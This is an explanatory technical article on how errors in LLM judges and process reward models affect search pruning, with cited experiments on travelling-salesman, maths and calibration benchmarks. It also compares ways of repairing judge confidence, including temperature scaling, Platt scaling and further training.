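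## What happens when a search discards options on a judge's score?

A judge's scoring errors matter more in a search than on a leaderboard, because the search loses any option it discards. Few studies have tracked whether a known right option survives this process. In the clearest one, using the judge's scores kept the right option no more often than choosing at random would have. Other searches have discarded options based on scores and cut computation by half or more with little loss of accuracy, but most of those tests can't show that the scores were responsible.

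### A judge picks the next city

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It makes a good test of pruning because a conventional solver can find the shortest tour exactly, so researchers know the right next city at every point. Qian and colleagues generated 24 random maps of 50 cities, solved them all, and used Ministral-3-14B, a small open model, as the judge to score candidates for the next city at selected points. Each decision in the main analysis had eight candidates, and the judge scored each one 16 times.

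The researchers chose the decisions before they saw any scores. On each map they took four control decisions, spread uniformly, and up to four hard ones, where the nearest city is not the right one. That gave 96 control decisions and 87 hard ones. The paper has no column for random pruning, but keeping four of eight candidates at random would lose the right one half the time.

| | Random pruning | Control decisions | Hard decisions |
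|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the right city | 4.5 | 4.58 | 5.11 |
| Right city lost, keeping four | 50% | 52.1% | 64.4% |
| Right city lost, keeping six | 25% | 24.0% | 39.1% |
| Maps where it survived every tested decision, keeping four | 1.5 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Maps where it survived every tested decision, keeping six | 7.6 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

(The random figures for whole maps assume four independent decisions on each.)

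The judge did about as well as chance on the control decisions and worse than chance on the hard ones. When the rule kept four cities, it discarded the right one in 56 of 87 cases, compared with the 43 or 44 expected by chance. The rule also kept any candidate that tied for fourth place, so it sometimes kept more than four, which makes the judge look slightly better than it was.

Averaging 16 scores from the judge instead of using one didn't help on the hard decisions. The right city's average rank was 5.11 both ways, although its average gap to the top-scoring city shrank from 20.5 points to 12.3.

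The experiment tested one 14-billion-parameter model on a spatial task that may suit language models badly, and a stronger judge could do much better. It also counted only the exact shortest tour as a success. Another city might begin a tour only slightly longer, so the results show how often pruning loses the best tour but not how much length it adds.

### Why more scores don't fix the order

The Game24 example shows how a judge could make the same mistake every time. The good step divides 8 by 8, while the two dead ends that outscore it make 12 (from 4 + 8) and 2 (from 8 ÷ 4). Both numbers look useful because they divide 24, but neither gives 24 with the 7 and 8 that remain. The scores in the example are invented, but a judge that did favour such numbers would do so on every reading, so averaging its scores would still leave the good step last.

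Averaging sixteen scores cuts the random noise to about a quarter but does not reduce the bias of up to $L$ points. The elimination rule of Qian and colleagues therefore needs a true gap of more than $4L$.

Take $L = 5$. Two equally good options can then score 10 points apart, if the judge overrates one by 5 and underrates the other by 5. A pipeline that wants to be sure can therefore discard an option only when the averages differ by more than 10. But bias can also hide a real difference. Two options whose true values are 20 points apart may score only 10 apart, and then the rule doesn't act. With noise included, the condition for safely discarding option B in favour of the best option A is

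$$2u(n_A) + 2u(n_B) < \Delta - 4L - \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of scores, $u$ is a margin for noise that shrinks as the scores accumulate, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. The rule protects every option within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

The guarantee requires many scores even when the gap is large enough. Suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, there are eight options, and the designer accepts a 5% chance of error. With $L = 5$ and no tolerance, the formula requires about 610 scores per option at a true gap of 30 points, and about 21,000 at a gap of 22. If the true gap is between 10 and 20 points, no number of scores is enough for this rule, though a better rule might still distinguish the options.

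In the Game24 example, top-2 pruning discards the good step, which trails the leader by 6 points. If each score can be biased by up to 5 points in either direction, the true gap could be anywhere from 16 points in the leader's favour to 4 points in the good step's favour.

Assuming a bias of five points may be optimistic. If the right city's average deficit of 12.3 points on the hard decisions contains no noise, the bias would have to be at least 6 points in each direction, which would make $4L$ about 25 points. Few options in a search are that far apart. In practice, Qian and colleagues fit a margin on solved tasks instead of estimating $L$. For Game24, the margin was between 20 and 50 points, depending on the search method.

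### Process reward models expect too much success

Many searches in mathematics use a process reward model instead of a general judge. Such a model is trained on labelled solution steps, so its scores might be better. Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they chose as the best small open model on a standard benchmark. To estimate the true chance of success from a partial solution, they had the language model that wrote it continue it many times and counted the right answers.

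The scores were too high for all six language models tested, especially on harder problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and 0.51 on AIME, a much harder American contest. That language model solved about 14% of the AIME problems in a single attempt.

Overestimated scores do no harm when a rule only ranks options, but they lead to too little work when the rule uses them to decide how much to do. Park and colleagues used the process reward model's scores to set how many answers to sample for each question, up to 64, aiming for a 99% chance of at least one right answer. On MATH500, the raw scores led to an average of 1.04 answers per question. One answer is enough only if it has at least a 99% chance of being right, so the model had given nearly every question a score that high from the question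 alone.

| Language model | One answer | Best of 64 | Number set by raw scores | Number set by calibrated scores | Answers used with calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |

With the process reward model's raw scores, accuracy fell to that of a single attempt. Retraining the model on measured success rates preserved most of the accuracy gained from generating 64 answers, while using between a quarter and two-thirds of the compute. On AIME, the calibrated scores reduced the number of answers by at most 9%, because hardly any problems were easy enough to need fewer.

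### Wrong steps that look right

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) looked at single steps instead of chances of success. On PRMBench, a collection of solutions with labelled errors, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model approved 95% of the correct steps, but also 69% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o, now an old model, approved 42% of the wrong steps. GenPRM-7B approved only 26% of the wrong steps but rejected almost half of the correct ones.

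Part of the cause is in the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset, 73% of the steps are labeled "correct" although only 14% of the complete solutions are right, because a solution usually goes well until its first mistake. A model trained on each step separately therefore learns to favor approval. Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen model on pairs of a right and a wrong next step after the same beginning. To get more wrong steps without new labels, they used later steps from the same solution, which may be true but come too early. The retrained model approved 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%.

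Whether that is a good trade depends on the pipeline. Agrawal and colleagues argue that it is, because wrong approvals limit what a search can achieve, whereas wrong rejections only slow it down. Their proof concerns best-of-n selection with a yes-or-no grader. Let a share $p$ of sampled answers be right, and let the grader approve a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones and reject a share $\beta$ of the right ones. If the pipeline returns an approved answer at random, its accuracy with unlimited samples is

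$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0$, the ceiling is 71%, however many answers the model samples. If the grader never approves a wrong answer ($\alpha = 0$), the ceiling is 100% for any $\beta$ below 1, and wrong rejections only make the search take longer. With $\alpha = 0.1$, wrong rejections also lower the ceiling, which falls to 56% if the grader rejects half of the right answers.

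The proof also assumes that the model can keep sampling new answers to replace the ones the grader rejects. A tree search that discards a correct step loses it unless it happens to generate that step again. If each correct step had to pass the grader independently, a correct ten-step solution would survive about two-thirds of the time with the original Qwen model and about a quarter of the time with the retrained one.

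Beam search partly avoids this problem because it ranks steps instead of approving them one by one, so a correct step with a low score is kept if the competing steps score even lower. With beam search, the retrained model did better than the original on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and a coding benchmark, with gains of up to 22%. It ranked steps better, even though it rejected three times as many correct steps at a fixed cutoff.

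### More candidates, more lucky errors

Ranking can also fail, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse a search that keeps the highest-scoring partial solution at each step. They call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the right answer. The search goes wrong when a non-viable candidate outscores all the viable ones. When there are many non-viable candidates, the judge is likely to score at least one of them too high by mistake.

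Suppose one viable step is truly better than every rival by twice the standard deviation of the noise in a score, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The chance that a wrong step comes out on top is then:

| Wrong candidates | Chance that one outscores the viable step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 15 | 41% |
| 63 | 62% |

The judge is equally good in every row. A weak language model makes the search more likely to discard every viable step, because it produces fewer viable steps and more wrong ones. Sampling more candidates raises the chance that at least one is viable, but it also gives wrong steps more chances to score highly. Keeping the top four instead of the top one helps, because the search then loses every viable step only if at least four wrong steps outscore all of them. Joo and Klabjan assume that scores become more reliable later in a solution, but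 that can't help a search that has already discarded its last viable branch.

Their experiments compare beam search, which discards partial answers early, with best-of-n, which judges only finished answers. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork o1-PRM as the judge with two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, on four sets of maths problems with budgets of 16 and 64 candidates. Beam search was less accurate than best-of-n in nine of the 16 settings, more accurate in five and equally accurate in two. Four of the five settings where it was more accurate used Phi-3.5-mini with the larger budget.

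Park and colleagues' results are just as mixed. On MATH500 with 64 candidates, beam search scored 70.2% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, compared with 82.4% for best-of-64. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, beam search scored 80.6% and best-of-64 scored 76.6%. Even with the same process reward model, early pruning can therefore help or hurt depending on which language model generates the steps.

Joo and Klabjan propose a pruning rule that leaves the scores alone but avoids keeping several near-copies, because a judge that overrates one of them probably overrates them all. When the search keeps two candidates with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the rule maximises

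$$s_1 + s_2 - B\sqrt{2 + 2k}$$

where $k$ measures their similarity from 0 to 1 and $B$ reflects how far the scores might be wrong. Suppose the top two candidates score 0.90 and 0.89 and are nearly identical, and a quite different one scores 0.80. With $B = 0.2$, the two near-copies are worth 1.79 − 0.40 = 1.39 together. The first and third are worth 1.70 − 0.28 = 1.42, so the rule keeps them and drops the second-best score.

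Keeping the surviving options varied beat ordinary beam search on MATH-500 in all four settings, by 0.6 to 4.4 points. The paper's headline gain of 17–35% is relative and depends heavily on AIME, where each year's contest has only 30 questions and a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% improvement. The text and the results table also disagree on some AIME scores. The MATH-500 results are better evidence that variety among the survivors protects a search from the judge's shared errors.

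### What pruning saves

The case for pruning is that exploring most branches of a search wastes time. *Dynamic Parallel Tree Search for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 91.3% of branches with below-average confidence ended with a lower reward than the best branch, and only 6.2% were the first to reach the best result.

Those numbers are hard to interpret because Ding and colleagues don't give the same rates for all branches. Only one branch in each search can be first to reach the best result, so the average branch's chance depends on how many finish. If 16 finish, the average is 6.25%, almost exactly the rate for low-confidence branches, and low confidence would tell us little. If five finish, the average is 20%, and low confidence would be an informative warning. In the Monte Carlo tree search they use as a baseline, the best answer was on average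 about the tenth to finish, so searches with 16 finished branches are quite plausible. "Best" here also means the highest score from a reward model, which may not be the correct answer.

The performance of the whole system is more persuasive. It searches several branches in parallel and takes a branch off the active list when the branch's confidence falls below a threshold. The threshold starts as a multiple of the average confidence so far. Across four small Qwen and Llama models and two sets of maths problems, the system ran 2 to 4 times faster than Monte Carlo tree search. Accuracy ranged from 1.3 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

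Some of that speed comes from parallel processing, and some from the rules that choose and drop branches. An ablation with Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500 separates the two effects. With parallel processing alone, the search took 108 seconds per problem and got 58.8% right. Adding the rules cut the time by more than half, to 45 seconds, with no visible loss of accuracy (59.2% right).

It is less clear that dropping low-confidence branches was responsible. Ding and colleagues tried five values for the multiplier in the threshold:

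| Multiplier | Branches stopped early | Accuracy | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 41.4% | 53.0% | 47.6 |
| 0.9 | 15.6% | 58.6% | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.1% | 58.0% | 46.3 |
| 0.6 | 6.1% | 57.4% | 44.4 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 56.6% | 38.4 |

Accuracy was more than five points lower when the search stopped about 41% of branches than when it stopped 16%, and stopping more branches saved no time. A mild cutoff may have improved accuracy a little, but the table shows no speedup from stricter cutoffs, and the fastest run stopped no branches. Stopping a branch is also less final than pruning it, because the branch returns to a pool and the search can pick it again.

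Park and colleagues tested something closer to real pruning, a beam search that used calibrated scores to decide how many partial solutions to keep at each step, up to eight. On MATH500, it generated between 33% and 90% as much text as a fixed beam search. Four of the six language models lost 1.4 to 2.2 points of accuracy. The other two, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, became more accurate. R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 70.2% to 83.2% while generating about a third as much text, but it had done badly with the fixed beam, and its new score only about matches its best-of-64 score.

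A cautious discarding rule can save much less. Qian and colleagues' fitted margin cut model requests by 6–9% on average without lowering average success.

### Better than pruning at random?

A high survival rate for the best branch proves little by itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) gives an example using Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. The search split the computation into branches by slightly disturbing the model's internal state, and a small classifier that read those states decided which branches continued. On nine tasks the classifier had not seen in training, the best branch survived 96 of 99 rounds of pruning (97%).

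But across all 48 tasks in the study, 93% of new branches ended with the same reward as the branch they came from. In 35 tasks, every branch had the same reward, so any pruning rule would have kept a best branch. Kirin concludes that only about five of the 48 tasks could have distinguished the classifier from random choice.

The chance of success at random is easy to work out. If $g$ of $n$ branches are equally good and the search keeps $k$ at random, at least one good branch survives with probability

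$$1 - \binom{n-g}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A search that keeps four of eight branches at random has a 50% chance of keeping at least one good branch if only one is good, 93% if three are, and 99% if four are. A judge that keeps a good branch 97% of the time is therefore excellent when only one branch is good, but worse than random when four are. The travelling salesman experiment is informative because each decision had exactly one right city.

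Kirin later ran a better test, fixing the analysis before generating any answers. The model wrote six complete answers to each of 180 difficult logic questions. A replay then pruned them as a live system would have, keeping the two answers the classifier ranked highest after 80 tokens and returning the one it ranked higher once both were complete. This got 45.6% of the questions right, compared with 43.9% for the 95th percentile of random prunings with the same budget. The early choices were therefore better than chance. There was still plenty of room for improvement, since 83% of the questions had a correct answer among the six.

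Random pruning is a weak baseline, because a designer could instead generate fewer answers and finish them all. Finishing three answers and letting the same classifier choose got 40.6% right. Pruning scored 5.0 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.2 to 12.2 points. Pruning scored 3.3 points higher than finishing four answers, and that interval also included zero. Pruning also used slightly more text than finishing three answers, 868 tokens per question against 814, because the model wrote the first 80 tokens of four answers that it then discarded.

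## Can temperature scaling or further training repair the confidence?

When Park and colleagues retrained a process reward model on measured success rates, its scores became accurate enough to use in deciding how many answers to sample. Most developers would rather not retrain a judge, and many can't, because they reach it through an API. The easiest alternative is temperature scaling, which divides the judge's logits by one fitted number without retraining it. This can bring average confidence into line with accuracy, but it doesn't make confidence better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Further training can do both, although nearly all the published tests are on question answering.

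### Fitting one number

Temperature scaling changes the softmax formula to

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of verdict $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. For a two-way verdict only the gap $g$ between the logits matters, and the confidence is $\sigma(g/T)$. A gap of 4 gives 98.2% confidence without scaling and 83.2% at $T = 2.5$.

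Scaling also changes the raw probability required to meet a pruning threshold. Reaching 95% at $T = 2.5$ requires a gap of $2.5 \times \ln 19 \approx 7.36$, which is a raw probability of about 99.94%. A 99% threshold corresponds to a raw probability of about 99.999%. A developer could make the same decisions by moving the threshold on the raw probabilities, but the fit shows where to put it.

Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that minimises the average log loss on labelled examples not used in training. The log loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the right verdict. If a judge has a gap of 4 on every verdict and is right on 80 of 100, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(4/T) = 0.8$, so $T = 4/\ln 4 \approx 2.89$.

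*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this loss is convex in $1/T$, so a simple search finds the minimum. Temperature scaling also works with closed models that return only probabilities, because raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same answer as using logits.

The fit fails if the calibration set contains no errors. The loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, which pushes the judge's confidence in every verdict toward 100%. This can easily happen with few labels. A judge that is right 97% of the time has a 61% chance of making no mistakes on 16 verdicts. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a mild penalty to the fit.

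Most APIs have a setting also called temperature. It applies the same formula while the model writes, so raising it makes the judge choose its less likely verdict more often. A calibration temperature is applied after the verdict is written and changes only the confidence.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's RLHF models of the time were badly calibrated, but that the same temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They described the test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't undo. Later tests have seldom found one temperature that suits several tasks.

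### What no temperature can change

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which keeps them in order, so the verdict never changes. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear correction of the logits has this property. A judge that is right on 64% of hard pairs is still right on 64% of them after scaling.

With two-way verdicts, scaling also preserves the order of cases by confidence, because $\sigma(g/T)$ rises with $g$ at every temperature, so AUROC stays the same. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) shows this with Gemma-31B and Qwen2.5-72B, which answered yes or no when asked whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered Gemma's ECE, but AUROC barely changed for either model. Answers stayed wrong wherever the wrong label had the higher logit.

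Temperature scaling can make saturated probabilities look more informative than they are. Raw values of 0.9995 and 0.99999 become 82% and 91% at $T = 5$. GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities on the fact-checking benchmark FEVER had an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, so a difference like that would be almost entirely noise.

Rounding confidence to exactly 1 removes even the noisy differences between verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and label probabilities but no text. JEV's confidence was exactly 1 on 2,332 of 4,850 judgements, and 2.2% of those verdicts were wrong. No temperature can lower a probability of exactly 1. A developer can cap it at, say, 0.999999 before scaling, but the result then depends on the choice of cap.

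Temperature scaling fails most seriously when a judge is more confident in its wrong verdicts, as Qwen3.5 models were on some benchmarks. Suppose half the verdicts have a gap of 4 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have a gap of 2 and are right 90% of the time. The best-fitting temperature is about 2.7, which gives the first half 81% confidence and the second half 68%. A pipeline that discards options only when confidence exceeds 75% would therefore act only on the less accurate half.

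Judges with three or more options, such as A, B and tie, are a partial exception. The verdict still can't change, but the order of the cases can:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9, −10 | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| 2, 1.2, 1.2 | 52.7% | 37.0% |

The verdict in the top row has one alternative that is nearly as likely, and the verdict below it has two less likely alternatives. A high temperature gives those two alternatives more weight, so the second verdict, which was slightly more confident, becomes much less confident. AUROC can therefore rise or fall.

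### Platt scaling and stated confidence

A stated confidence $s$ has no logits behind it that a developer can read, but its log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, can take their place. Platt scaling then fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat{s} = \sigma\left(a \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case where $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, a stated confidence of 95% becomes 62%, and 80% becomes 42%.

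The offset $b$ matters because a temperature can't move a probability across 50%. If a pointwise judge gives 90% to answers that are right only 20% of the time, even a very high temperature lowers that only to 50%. A result in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fits this pattern. On the factual questions of PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.568. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.302 and Platt scaling to 0.008, each fitted on half the data and tested on the other half. On MMLU, where the ECE started at only 0.176, the two methods did about equally well.

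*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found a similar difference when it combined many judges' verdicts into one score. On JudgeBench, the log loss was 0.545 after temperature scaling and 0.012 after Platt scaling. The combined scores were biased in one direction. Platt scaling can correct this because it includes an offset, but temperature scaling can't. Temperature scaling is enough for some judges, though. The small trained classifier in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) was already reasonably calibrated, and a temperature of 1.75 made its calibration nearly perfect.

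A drawback of the offset is that it can reverse a verdict in pairwise judging. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.3$, a 52% probability that A is better becomes 45%, so the pipeline would choose B instead.

Platt scaling also tends to squeeze the scores together. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) fitted it on 1,000 labelled examples from each of nine datasets. Calibration error often fell from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but the scores bunched near the overall rate of correct answers. For this reason the paper prefers temperature scaling, which keeps the ranking, though Platt scaling keeps it too as long as $a$ is positive. If every score ends up between 68% and 74%, a pipeline that prunes at 95% never prunes, which is the right outcome when the judge's confidence barely ranks its correct verdicts above its wrong ones.

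A written "100%" has infinite log-odds, so *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) caps it at 0.999999, which has log-odds of 13.8. A written "99%" has log-odds of only 4.6, so a few wrong answers at "100%" can dominate the fit.

### When the task changes

Guo and colleagues assumed that the calibration examples resemble the cases that come later. Li, Miao and colleagues fitted JEV's temperature separately on three judging tasks and got 0.65 on RewardBench, 2.15 on JudgeBench and 4.45 on HaluEval, where the judge checks answers against supplied evidence. These temperatures change a raw confidence of 90% to 97%, 74% and 62%, respectively.

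Even on new examples from the same benchmark, the fitted temperature improved log loss only on HaluEval, from 0.496 to 0.304. Log loss worsened from 0.449 to 0.475 on JudgeBench and from 0.192 to 0.216 on RewardBench. The fitting samples were probably too small. The RewardBench temperature came from about 64 pairs, and JEV is right on 92.5% of that benchmark, so the fit depended on roughly five errors.

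The improvement on HaluEval is also doubtful, because some of the original labels are wrong. When people rechecked disputed labels in a subset of 240 answers, only 10 of JEV's 30 apparent errors were real. Fitting a temperature to the original labels therefore lowers JEV's confidence in many correct verdicts.

Afrin and Shihab ran the broadest test of whether a correction carries over to a new task. Their judges stated the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks that included maths, code, summaries and trivia. The main experiment tried every ordered pair of tasks for each of eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, a total of 448 transfers. They counted a transfer as harmful if it made the Brier score worse than it was with no correction.

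| Correction | Labels used for fitting | ECE | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature | 24 from another task | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt | 24 from another task | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 from the new task | 0.257 | 12% |

Platt scaling's extra parameter made it riskier to transfer between tasks. Sixteen labels from the new task helped more than 24 from another task, although the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for temperature scaling's harm rate runs from 2% to 26% with the other task's labels and from 0% to 24% with the new task's. Even the best correction left an ECE of about 0.25. Temperature scaling left AUROC unchanged at 0.611.

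A correction fitted on another task could hurt stronger judges more, since their confidence was better to begin with. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task lowered it by 0.052.

Afrin and Shihab show that a developer can't reliably spot a bad transfer just by checking whether the judge's accuracy differs between the tasks. Suppose a judge gives half the answers 25% and half 75%. On one task those probabilities are right, and on another they are exactly reversed. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but the calibration error is zero on the first and 0.5 on the second. In their data, the accuracy gap was only weakly related to harm from Platt scaling, and the relation nearly vanished when a different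 model wrote the answers.

A correction fitted on other tasks can also lead to worse decisions. In one test, the pipeline accepted an answer if the judge's confidence was at least 50% and otherwise abstained, which carried half the penalty of an error. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks pushed many scores below 50%, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

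### Letting the temperature vary

One response to these failures is to give each case its own temperature. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, added one small layer that reads the model's last hidden state and predicts a temperature for each token. They trained it on general instructions and answers, then tested it on unrelated questions. These are the ECEs for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023:

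| Benchmark | No scaling | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

A single temperature helped little here because it is fitted to every token in a response, and only a few of them carry the answer. The adaptive version used an extra layer and a special training loss, which pulled the prediction towards equal probabilities for all tokens when the model's top token was wrong. With ordinary log loss instead, its ECE on MMLU was 0.226, so the special loss accounts for most of the improvement over a single temperature.

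Adaptive scaling never changes the top token, but it can change which verdicts get the highest confidence. A gap of 4 between two logits gives 73% confidence at a temperature of 4, while a gap of 2 gives 88% at a temperature of 1. Adaptive scaling could therefore improve AUROC for two-way verdicts, which one shared temperature can't do. Xie and colleagues report ECE and Brier scores but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether it did. The method needs access to the model's hidden states, so it can't be used with most closed judges.

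*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model itself. Its method, CALM, gives each token $i$ its own temperature $\tau_i$ and offset $l_i$, so the token's logit $z_i$ becomes $z_i/\tau_i + l_i$. The method is called bilevel because it solves two nested problems. The inner problem trains the model to give right answers under the current adjustments. The outer problem chooses the adjustments that spread the model's predictions most evenly on held-out questions, which need no labels. CALM assumes that the model starts out overconfident, since spreading out an underconfident model's predictions would make it even less confident.

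The table gives ECE on multiple-choice exam questions. The mismatched source was Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers.

| Model | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM trained on Alpaca | Temperature from exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
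| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 |

With mismatched data, CALM did better than temperature scaling on three of the four models, although Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. But temperature scaling fitted on exam questions had the lowest ECE in every row. When Jin and colleagues trained CALM on exam questions too, temperature scaling still did better on all four. CALM is therefore useful mainly for a developer who has no labelled examples from the task.

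### Retraining on right answers

Xiao and colleagues had earlier tried plain further training on the same four models. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) trains a preference-tuned model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and their correct answers, using the same cross-entropy loss as instruction tuning. Learning the subject is meant to make the model less sure of its wrong answers. Xiao and colleagues measured ECE on new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that was not in the training data.

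| Model | Same sources: before | Temperature | CFT | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

CFT beat temperature scaling on all four models with familiar questions and raised accuracy by one to four points. On ARC-Challenge, each method did better on two models, with CFT far ahead on OLMo 2 and Mistral. A stricter measure checks the probability of every option, not only the chosen one. By that measure, temperature scaling did better on all four models with familiar questions, but CFT did better on three of the four on ARC-Challenge.

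These gains did not hold up well in the later paper. Jin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, used CFT as a baseline and measured an ECE of about 0.24 for every model on matched exam questions. Overtraining may be the reason, because CFT raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points in their runs and so changed the models much more than in the earlier runs. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar result with a heavier version of their method, which raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left its ECE at 0.090. For a developer who has labels from the right task, fitting a temperature takes less compute than CFT and is less sensitive to the training settings.

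### Training the stated number

Stated confidence is easier to train directly, because a loss can compare the number the model writes with whether its answer was right. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each confidence value $i$ from 0 to 100, and minimise

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answers of a certain kind are right 60% of the time, always writing "90" costs 0.33 on average and always writing "60" costs 0.24, the lowest possible. The model doesn't need anyone to supply the correct confidence for each example.

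Training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over five test datasets, ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5. These averages include HotpotQA itself, where Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041. On StrategyQA, which the training data did not cover, Llama's ECE fell only from 0.147 to 0.139.

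Reinforcement learning can use a similar penalty. A method called RLCR gives the model a reward of

$$z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 95% earns −0.90 and a wrong answer at 10% earns −0.01, so the reward no longer ignores overconfidence.

Repairing confidence through reinforcement learning is difficult because a model learns only from the confidence values it states during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three recent reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. If a model almost never writes "30%", reinforcement learning has few chances to reward it for doing so.

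CalibSFT, the proposed remedy, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. On a question with a 60% success rate, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the targets average 60% across all 50 answers. The training set contains equal numbers of answers at each target value. The model learns the reasoning only from right answers but learns the confidence from all answers.

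The results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight maths benchmarks and eight others that the training data did not cover, were:

| Training | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Unlike scaling, the combined training improved discrimination. The gain on unfamiliar tasks was smaller than in maths, and the ECE there was still 0.182.

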